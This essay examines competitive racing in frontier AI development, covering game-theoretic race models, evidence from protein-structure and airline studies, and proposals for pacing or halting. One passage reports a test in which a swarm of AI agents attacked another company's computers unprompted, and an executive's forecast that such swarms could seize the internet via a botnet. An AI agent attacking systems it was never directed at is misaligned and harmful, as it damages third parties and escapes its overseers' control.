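# Racing and caution in frontier AI: commercial rivalry, geopolitical rivalry and the case for a mixed public policy

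## What is the race, and what is the argument about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those that companies are training to surpass them. These companies are called developers or labs. OpenAI makes GPT-6.2 Astra, which was the newest frontier model in early December 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. OpenAI's closest rivals are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies work at or near the same level. Nobody has settled where the frontier begins. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to draw the line using a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). He wants the body to move the line as models improve.

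In the same proposal, published in July 2026, Hassabis described the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He granted that the competition speeds up progress and its benefits, but complained that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

### Two contests

Developers compete for customers, capital and staff. They need capital because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history. Investors who put in such sums expect a company to stay near the front.

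States compete for power and security. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both replies are second-hand, from Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

The two contests intensify each other. A developer that dislikes a rule can warn its government that the rule will help a foreign rival, and a government that wants a national lead has a reason to listen. Experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, said that racing leads companies to lobby for deregulation, and that commercial pressure and geopolitical tension may each make the other worse. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier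 AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### What turns a contest into a race

Competition becomes a race when there is a reward for finishing first or a penalty for finishing second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development to what economists call a winner-take-all contest, in which whoever first reaches a key capability gains far more than the runner-up. A race dynamic follows when the wish to be first, or the fear of being second, leads each competitor to move faster or spend less on safety than they would if they all decided together. Fear of being second can be enough to produce this dynamic. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which players who lagged were more inclined to pick the unsafe option.

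The phrase "than all would choose together" depends on a second idea, the externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose action causes it. For example, a factory owner keeps the profit from running another shift while the neighbours breathe most of the smoke, so the owner runs more shifts than they would all agree on if they had to decide jointly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this idea to developers. A developer that speeds up keeps its better odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' stakes as well as its own, and it considers only its own. Developers in this model also ignore the public's losses, so even a cartel that took all its members' stakes into account would go too fast from everyone else's point of view.

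### Going faster and taking less care

Writers on the subject often treat two effects of competition as one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, says in a single sentence that a race would shorten the time available for work on alignment and divert resources from safety research. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.) The two effects should be treated separately because either can occur without the other and they call for different remedies.

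The speed effect is that rivalry brings everyone to a given level of capability sooner. Researchers, regulators and the public have less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. This can happen even if every developer funds its safety teams generously.

The safety effect is that each developer takes less care, whatever its speed. For example, it might run fewer tests or move chips from safety research to capability research. A developer has one stock of computing power for serving customers, improving its models and making them safer, so using more for one leaves less for the others. The safety effect too can occur alone, since an industry could advance slowly and still be careless.

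An audit of a company's safety practices addresses the second effect but not the first. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast they develop. In Gan's illustrative scenario, making every developer raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, whereas a common slower pace lowers it to about 4 per cent. The scenario shows how much the two effects can differ in size, but its figures are not estimates. The 75 per cent is one group's judgement for a worked example, and the benefit of a slower pace depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps accumulating over time.

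### What caution can mean

The mildest form of caution is longer testing. Hassabis proposes that developers give their models to his proposed standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. A developer can also delay releasing a finished model. This protects the public from a faulty product, but the developer may keep using the model internally to build the next one. In Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a collection of responses to the plan, one critic, Eli Tyre, asks whether a company could avoid review altogether by never releasing its best model.

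Pacing goes further by deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. ChinaTalk likewise counts limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research as pacing, but does not count holding back finished models. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in November 2026, when it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and continued smaller-scale research meanwhile, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported.

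Much of the discussion of pacing concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Recursive self-improvement is full when no human takes part, but partial forms already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The worry is that each generation would shorten the wait for the next, while the people checking the results would work no faster than before.

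The last form of caution is to stop, either for a period or for good.

### The argument in five premises

Hassabis, Amodei and the employees put the case in different words, and none of them sets it out step by step. Laid out in order it runs like this:

1. Being first to more capable AI pays, in profit for a company and in power or security for a state.
2. Each competitor therefore goes faster, or takes more risk at a given speed, than all of them would choose jointly.
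3. The understanding that safety needs takes time to acquire.
4. Mistakes may be large and hard to reverse, and outsiders would bear much of the cost.
5. Private incentives will therefore not supply enough care.

The argument does not need the first premise to be true, because a competitor that believes in a great prize will act as if there were one. The second premise is less secure than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that conduct which is rational for each competitor may not be safe for all, but adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. The step from the first premise to the second is therefore a claim about how strong these forces are, and evidence could count against it.

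The third premise is that money cannot replace calendar time. A rich company can quickly hire staff and buy chips, but it cannot study a system that does not exist yet. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks models are now rich enough to learn from, and that one or two extra years of alignment work before the critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a delay helps only if someone uses it to learn. Otherwise it can even add danger, because the world spends longer living with systems it does not understand.

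An incident in July 2026 gives the fourth premise some concrete support. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. No one was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei argues that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That is one executive's forecast, and the incident itself establishes only that a developer's mistake can harm a third party.

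In the fifth premise, "enough" care means as much as everyone affected would want, which is more than developers would choose for themselves. Developers have private reasons to be careful, including the threat of lawsuits, customers' worries and employees' consciences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a race to the top, in which better safety practices help a company attract recruits or customers and rivals copy those practices. He calls this effect very strong but still asks for legislation. These private reasons are weakest for rare, enormous losses, because a company can lose no more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for such risks, competition and companies' concern for their own survival reinforce each other and push care further below the efficient level.

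### From the argument to a policy

The five premises leave open what a government should do. The second step of the argument adds that the benefits of AI are also large. Amodei expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Hassabis compares its likely effect to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. If anything close to this is true, a halt would also harm people, including those who die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time. The conclusion is that policy should mix incentives for developers to keep building with duties to meet safety requirements that competition would not impose.

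Hassabis calls this attitude cautious optimism. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* quotes him describing it as "the sensible and correct strategy" when uncertainty and stakes are both high. This optimism assumes that people can make advanced AI acceptably safe, given time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that Hassabis passes over how much experts disagree. Soares said some put the chance of total catastrophe near 5 per cent and others at 50 or more. A mixed policy is easier to defend if the chance is near 5 per cent than if it is 50 or more.

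OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, frames the same trade-off from commercial, national and human perspectives. From the commercial perspective, competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to keep power from concentrating. From the national perspective, the most capable systems are increasingly important to a country's security. The human perspective is humanity's interest in keeping control of its future. The five premises barely cover the commercial perspective. This matters because a policy that ended the race by leaving only one developer would give up the choice and dispersal of power that rivalry brings. Altman and Brockman say they want an industry in which many companies can succeed, with common safety standards and limits that move as safeguards improve, according to People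 Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They are also competitors, and common standards would bind their rivals as well as OpenAI.

### The main positions

People who want to accelerate AI development believe that the benefits, or the danger of letting a rival win, outweigh the risks of haste. Trump's reply to Amodei is one example. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, belongs in this group for a different reason. According to Mowshowitz's unfriendly paraphrase, he thinks existing laws and incentives are sufficient, which in effect denies the fifth premise. Someone with Trump's view can accept all five premises and still want to accelerate, as long as he thinks coming second is worse than the risks of haste.

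Those who favor pacing, including Amodei and the signatories of the employees' statement, want development to continue at a speed that safety work can match. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

People who want to halt AI development accept the argument's premises but reject its second step. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities) and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

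Some skeptics question the race itself, or the catastrophe it is said to lead to. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has called the idea of general intelligence built on language models "complete BS", as quoted in The Decoder. If he is right, the companies are spending fortunes on a goal that their present methods cannot reach, and the danger in the fourth premise shrinks to that of a powerful but ordinary technology. Others question motives. Some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of the share offering, according to Alberto, who thinks Amodei is mostly honest. Critics cited in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) warn that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up.

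## Why would rivals take risks that none of them wants?

Economists have long studied how firms race for patents. Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980) wrote early models of such races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes these models as relating the structure of a market to how intensively and how fast firms do research.

A race can bring more research, sooner, than society would choose. Suppose a drug patent is worth $100 million to the lab that finds the drug first and nothing to anyone else. Joining the search costs $20 million, and a lab working alone needs ten years on average. If n equally good labs search independently, the discovery takes 10/n years on average, and each lab can expect $100/n million from the patent. A fifth lab can still break even, because its expected share is $20 million.

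Suppose that each year of earlier arrival is worth $10 million to society. The second lab saves five years, worth $50 million, which is far more than it costs. The third saves 20 months, worth about $17 million, which is less than it costs. Two labs would therefore be best for society, with a discovery in five years, but competition produces five labs, $100 million of spending and a discovery in two years. The late entrants cover their costs mostly by taking chances of winning from the other labs, which adds nothing to the total benefit. But the result depends on the value of earlier arrival. If a year were worth $50 million, even the fifth lab would be worth its cost.

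The losers of a patent race waste only their own money. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the older models of such races leave out the possibility that one firm's research causes a disaster for all the firms.

### Two games that need different remedies

Suppose two equally matched developers must each decide whether to race or hold back. A developer that races beats one that holds back, and two that make the same choice have equal chances. If the winner raced, its system causes a disaster with probability 25 per cent, and if it held back there is no danger. A disaster leaves both with nothing. A safe win is worth 100, and the loser gets 100 minus whatever it costs to come second. If that cost is 80, the expected payoffs (A's first, then B's) are:

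| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 15, 75 |
| A races | 75, 15 | 45, 45 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 75 by racing instead of 60, and if B races, A gets 45 instead of 15. The same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 45 each, although both would prefer the 60 they would each get if both held back.

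If coming second costs only 40 and nothing else changes, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 80, 80 | 45, 75 |
| A races | 75, 45 | 60, 60 |

Racing against a developer that holds back now brings 75, while holding back together brings 80, so each developer would hold back if it were sure the other would too. But if one races, the other still does best by racing, so two developers that distrust each other will both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. With these payoffs, A does better by holding back only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that B will hold back.

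In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless, because each side would break it even if it knew the other would keep its own. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by fining developers that race or by making second place less painful. In an assurance game, fines are unnecessary, but each side needs evidence that the other will hold back, such as the results of inspections. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a developer that plans to race also gains if its rival holds back, and so has a reason to lie.

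*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, varies the size of the winner's advantage, and argues that self-interest could drive countries towards the moratorium. The same technology, with the same dangers, can produce either game. In the tables above, halving the loss from coming second is enough to turn one into the other.

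### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) replace the yes-or-no choice with a sliding scale and allow any number of teams. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

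A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, since skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. All teams then face the same problem and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. The equilibrium follows from asking what one team would gain or lose by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

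- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The loss is therefore ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety where the gain from a further cut equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(ne). If μ is at least ne, even the first cut brings no net gain, so every team chooses full safety. The safety level is therefore s = min(1, μ/(ne)), as in the paper, and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

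With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams settle on s = 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk, while five teams settle on s = 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams but only falls to 60 per cent with five. Eliminating the risk with five teams would require an enmity of 0.2 or less. The teams in this model run these risks because each is choosing its best reply to the others, not because any of them is reckless by temperament.

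### What rivals know about each other

In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues work out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | No capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

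In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, risk depends on the gap between the top two. To overtake a leader with safety s across a capability gap Δ, the runner-up must drop its own safety to s − Δ. This isn't worth doing if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety no higher than Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, which leaves almost no room for precautions when the gap is tiny.

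Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers today can use one another's released models, although Fudenberg and Koh note that internal models may be more advanced than the public ones. This puts developers somewhere between the last two columns, which differ from each other much less than either differs from the first.

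The claim that public information is more dangerous than private information turned out to depend on modelling assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep most of the two-state set-up but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead helps. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 65 per cent when m is 6. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which m is infinite and even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

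Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because giving up a precaution then adds more to a state's chance of victory. Public information is the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness is high, above m = 6 in the paper's illustration. Below that point openness reduces risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the harm done when others learn they are nearly level.

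Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A public count might have prevented the buildup. But the public launch of Sputnik showed Washington how close the space race was, and the United States sped up its own satellite project. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

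### When a follower gambles

In the 2013 model with public information, races are more dangerous when they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the opposite can hold when rivals can wait. In its preliminary model, two states gain knowledge over time. At each step, a state can deploy a technology at the limit of what it understands, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version wins more often but causes more disasters, which hurt both states.

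The follower gambles by deploying before it catches up if the two states are highly adversarial and its technology is fairly good. If the rivalry is moderate or its technology is poor, it deploys only if it catches up. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when the follower would otherwise gamble, the shared risk falls if it draws level. A state that has caught up can hope to win later with technology it understands, whereas one that is somewhat behind may see haste as its only chance. A state that is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble either.

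The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports the same conclusion, because players who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. The risk in that experiment was private, so the result is evidence of followers' desperation but little evidence of how people treat a danger to everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play a race of this type, uses a similar rule. Both companies build up risk with each unsafe choice, but only the one that finishes ahead can suffer the setback, so a follower's unsafe choices can't harm it unless it goes on to win.

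### When a rule would help

A rule that slows a race can be useful or wasteful, depending on the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when each is the case. In its main example, a company that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Companies in the model copy whichever behaviour brings the largest gains.

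In the first case, the prize is near and much larger than anything companies earn along the way. If all the companies cut corners, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but run a risk p of losing it. As a group, they do better than if all were careful when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below about 0.33. But a company that cuts corners can also beat careful rivals to the prize. This advantage makes cutting corners spread until p reaches about 0.78, so between about 0.33 and 0.78 it spreads even though it leaves the group worse off.

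Regulation helps only when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, where companies would all be better off being careful but end up careless. Above 0.78 they are careful without regulation, and below 0.33 a rule would destroy more value than it saved. When the prize is distant and companies depend on what they earn in the meantime, careful companies do better, and Han and colleagues find conditions in which policy should encourage more risk-taking.

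These dividing lines count only the racers' own payoffs. If a setback also hurts customers or bystanders, as in the fourth premise of the argument for caution, regulation does harm in fewer cases. So 0.33 is best read as an upper limit on the risk at which haste could be good for everyone, given the example's assumption about speed.

### The newest models

Uncertainty about a costly and irreversible step normally makes it rational to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this can stop being true in a winner-takes-all race. Fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner. A developer that expects its rival to launch an equally dangerous system therefore ignores the catastrophe when deciding whether to race, since it faces the same danger either way. In the right-hand column of both two-by-two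 tables, for example, B races and the risk is 25 per cent whatever A does. The reasoning fails if one developer's restraint would make the outcome safer.

Gan tries to separate the effect of competing for leadership from the effect of each lab ignoring the losses it imposes on others. In an illustrative scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. If the full-speed race carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, ending the contest for leadership closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent of the gap.

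Those shares depend on the order of the calculation. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 and 44 per cent, so neglect of others' losses also matters a good deal. Gan also infers the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. If the whole transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce that half share.

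Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that more labs make the race more dangerous. His remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, so that no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals also see what they publish. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a narrower exchange, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees to stay away from one kind of technology.

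Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finishing line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate g, and the firms can advance faster than that. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms are at risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

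The outcome depends on how this hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below 0.5. If it is above 1, an equilibrium with pacing exists, and permanent all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

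Between the cutoffs, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Strictly inside that range, both prefer pacing, much as in an assurance game, but neither can bring it about alone. In a worked example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That small difference is enough to make the leader race, though it would slow down if its rival did too.

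Secrecy makes this worse because, when firms can see only released models, a firm that cheats has time to build a lead before its rival reacts. With a hazard in the middle range (and never above the upper cutoff), pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. This is compatible with the 2013 model's warning about public information because the two models make different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose only once, so a team that learns about its rivals can adjust its own safety but can't respond to a rival that cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, and a firm can respond to a breach only after seeing it.

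### How a safety advance turns into speed

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, an effect economists call risk compensation. The two-by-two tables show that this effect can more than cancel a gain in safety. If the loss from coming second stays at 80 but racing carries a 45 per cent risk of disaster, racing against a developer that holds back brings 55, which is less than the 60 from joint restraint. The developers are then in an assurance game, and if they trust each other, neither races and there is no disaster. If researchers then cut the danger of racing to 25 per cent, the payoffs return to those of the prisoner's dilemma, both developers race, and the actual risk rises from zero to 25 per cent.

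Stafford and colleagues find the same jump in their model. In one example with low enmity, the follower can wait in equilibrium only if deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a disaster risk above about 17 per cent. Just below that figure, both states always deploy at the limit, and the overall danger is higher than before the technology was made safer. Neither state can then act more recklessly, so any further improvement reduces the danger. In this model, safety research increases the danger when it makes a technology safe enough for states to accept the risk of using it but still leaves it dangerous.

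The kind of safety advance also affects whether firms race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, making it less hazardous to run ahead of the safety threshold favours racing. A better emergency stop for systems nobody understands would have this effect. Quicker progress in understanding those systems would instead move the threshold forward faster, which favours pacing because firms that stay within it give up less growth.

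### The assumptions behind the results

Most of these models assume a single winner, and in the 2013 version only the winner's system can do harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause harm too, states take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. An industry in which several companies run powerful systems at once looks more like this variant.

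They also assume that a competitor loses a lot by coming second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If the market has room for several successful companies, e may be low, and in the 2013 model the danger falls quickly as e falls.

For rivals to take such risks, safety must also slow them down. The 2013 model assumes this by subtracting s from c. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly supports this assumption, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Precautions that win customers, as in Amodei's race to the top, are an exception. Only evidence about real firms can show how common such precautions are.

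Finally, the players in these models know the payoffs and the size of the danger, even when they are unsure of each other's capability. Real developers disagree about the danger, and the one with the lowest estimate can lead a more worried rival to race. If one of the two developers with 80 to lose believes that racing carries a 25 per cent risk and the other believes the risk is 45 per cent, the optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would have held back if its rival had, but once the optimist races, it expects 33 from racing too and only 11 from holding back, so it also races.

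## Does commercial competition make developers less careful?

Models of races show how rivalry could make developers careless, but they can't show that it does. A direct test would compare two similar developers, one with rivals and one without. That isn't possible in frontier AI, where every developer has rivals. The best causal evidence comes from studies of biologists racing to publish the shapes of proteins.

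### Scientists in a hurry

A protein's shape helps explain what it does and how a drug might act on it. When researchers work out a protein's shape, they deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether competition for that credit lowers the quality of the work. The archive suits the question because it scores each shape on how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of the protein's importance.

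Hill and Stein first had to work out which proteins were likely to attract rivals. For 20,434 proteins whose structures had been solved for the first time, they collected facts that a researcher could have known beforehand, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then used a statistical model to predict from these facts how often other scientists would cite the result. The predictions explain only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, but they separate promising proteins from unpromising ones well enough for a comparison.

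The chance that two teams were racing to solve a protein was about 6 per cent near the bottom of the ranking (the 10th percentile) and almost 4 percentage points higher near the top (the 90th percentile). Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, which cut the time between collecting the data and depositing the result by 11 per cent, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical promising structure was worse than about three quarters of the unpromising ones.

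Difficulty seems to explain little of the gap in quality between work on promising proteins and work on others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty, the gap shrank by only a tenth. Nor does the gap seem to exist just because careless scientists prefer promising proteins, since the same scientist did worse work on her promising projects than on her other ones.

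The most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Their scientists have much less reason to care about being first, and they publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. Their quality dropped less on promising proteins than other scientists' did, and they spent slightly longer on those proteins. If promising proteins were just harder, quality should have dropped equally for both groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate makes scientists finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

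Structures that actually ended up in a race fit this pattern less well. They were finished about five months early, but their quality was hardly lower than that of the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that the races visible in the archive measure that fear poorly.

They also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some, chosen at random, that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, the others in 17. Expecting a rival reduced the number of quality checks they planned by only 3.4 per cent, and by 5 to 10 per cent for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses, found similar effects in most of the other sciences it covered. This suggests that competition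 changes speed much more than deliberate care. The random assignment makes the survey good evidence of cause, but it measures what scientists say they would do.

### From proteins to AI

Hill and Stein name conditions under which their result should hold in other fields. Researchers must agree on which projects are valuable, or they won't crowd into the same ones. Losing the race must carry a penalty, and spending more time on a project must improve the work.

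AI developers probably meet the first condition, since they sell similar products to similar customers. The penalty for losing is harder to compare. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that a beaten team gets 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner. Biologists rush even though second place keeps most of the reward, which suggests that a race can make people hurry even when it is far from winner-takes-all. Extra time would probably help developers test a model and repair its faults, because that work takes steady effort, like refining a protein structure. But a few more months might bring nothing if making AI safe requires a new idea that nobody can schedule.

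The consequences of poor work also differ. Later teams usually redo a bad structure, and over the years they recover most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. That is wasteful, but a bad structure does little harm in the meantime. A faulty AI system may be acting on its users' behalf for as long as the fault remains. But a developer can often correct a model after release, while a biologist usually has to start again with a new experiment. A developer may also lose customers or be sued by people its system has harmed.

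The protein evidence is therefore good support for one step of the argument, that people hurry when they fear a rival will finish first, and their work suffers. We can't infer from it how large the effect is in AI.

### Airlines under financial pressure

Airlines are closer to AI developers in that their mistakes can kill people. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline that earned less in one year had more accidents in the next. She counted every accident that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over time.

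When an airline's operating margin (its profit from operations as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The estimated effect is larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it unlikely that the pattern exists merely because good managers produce both profits and safety.

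The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample. Profit had no clear effect on accidents among the largest, although the data are too limited to show that large and small airlines differ. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, may watch them more closely.

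Rose's study measures the effect of low profits, and competition is only one cause of low profits. The period after 1978, when Congress let US airlines compete freely on fares and routes, is a better test of competition itself. Rose found no rise in accident risk in that period. The FAA kept its safety rules throughout, so her data fit the view that fierce competition is compatible with safety when a regulator enforces minimum standards. They don't prove it, because better aircraft and air traffic control were also reducing accidents.

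A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its target, an accident became 7 per cent less likely. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their target, where a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Madsen, who did the analysis, doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

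Both airline studies are relevant to Anthropic's stock listing of November 2026. The money it raised should ease the kind of pressure Rose studied, because a company with ample cash doesn't have to skimp on testing. But investors expect a listed company to meet financial targets, and Madsen's results suggest that a target just within reach can also be dangerous. Neither study includes a company that spends as heavily on growth as AI developers do, so the findings are a reason to watch Anthropic's conduct after the listing, but not enough to predict it.

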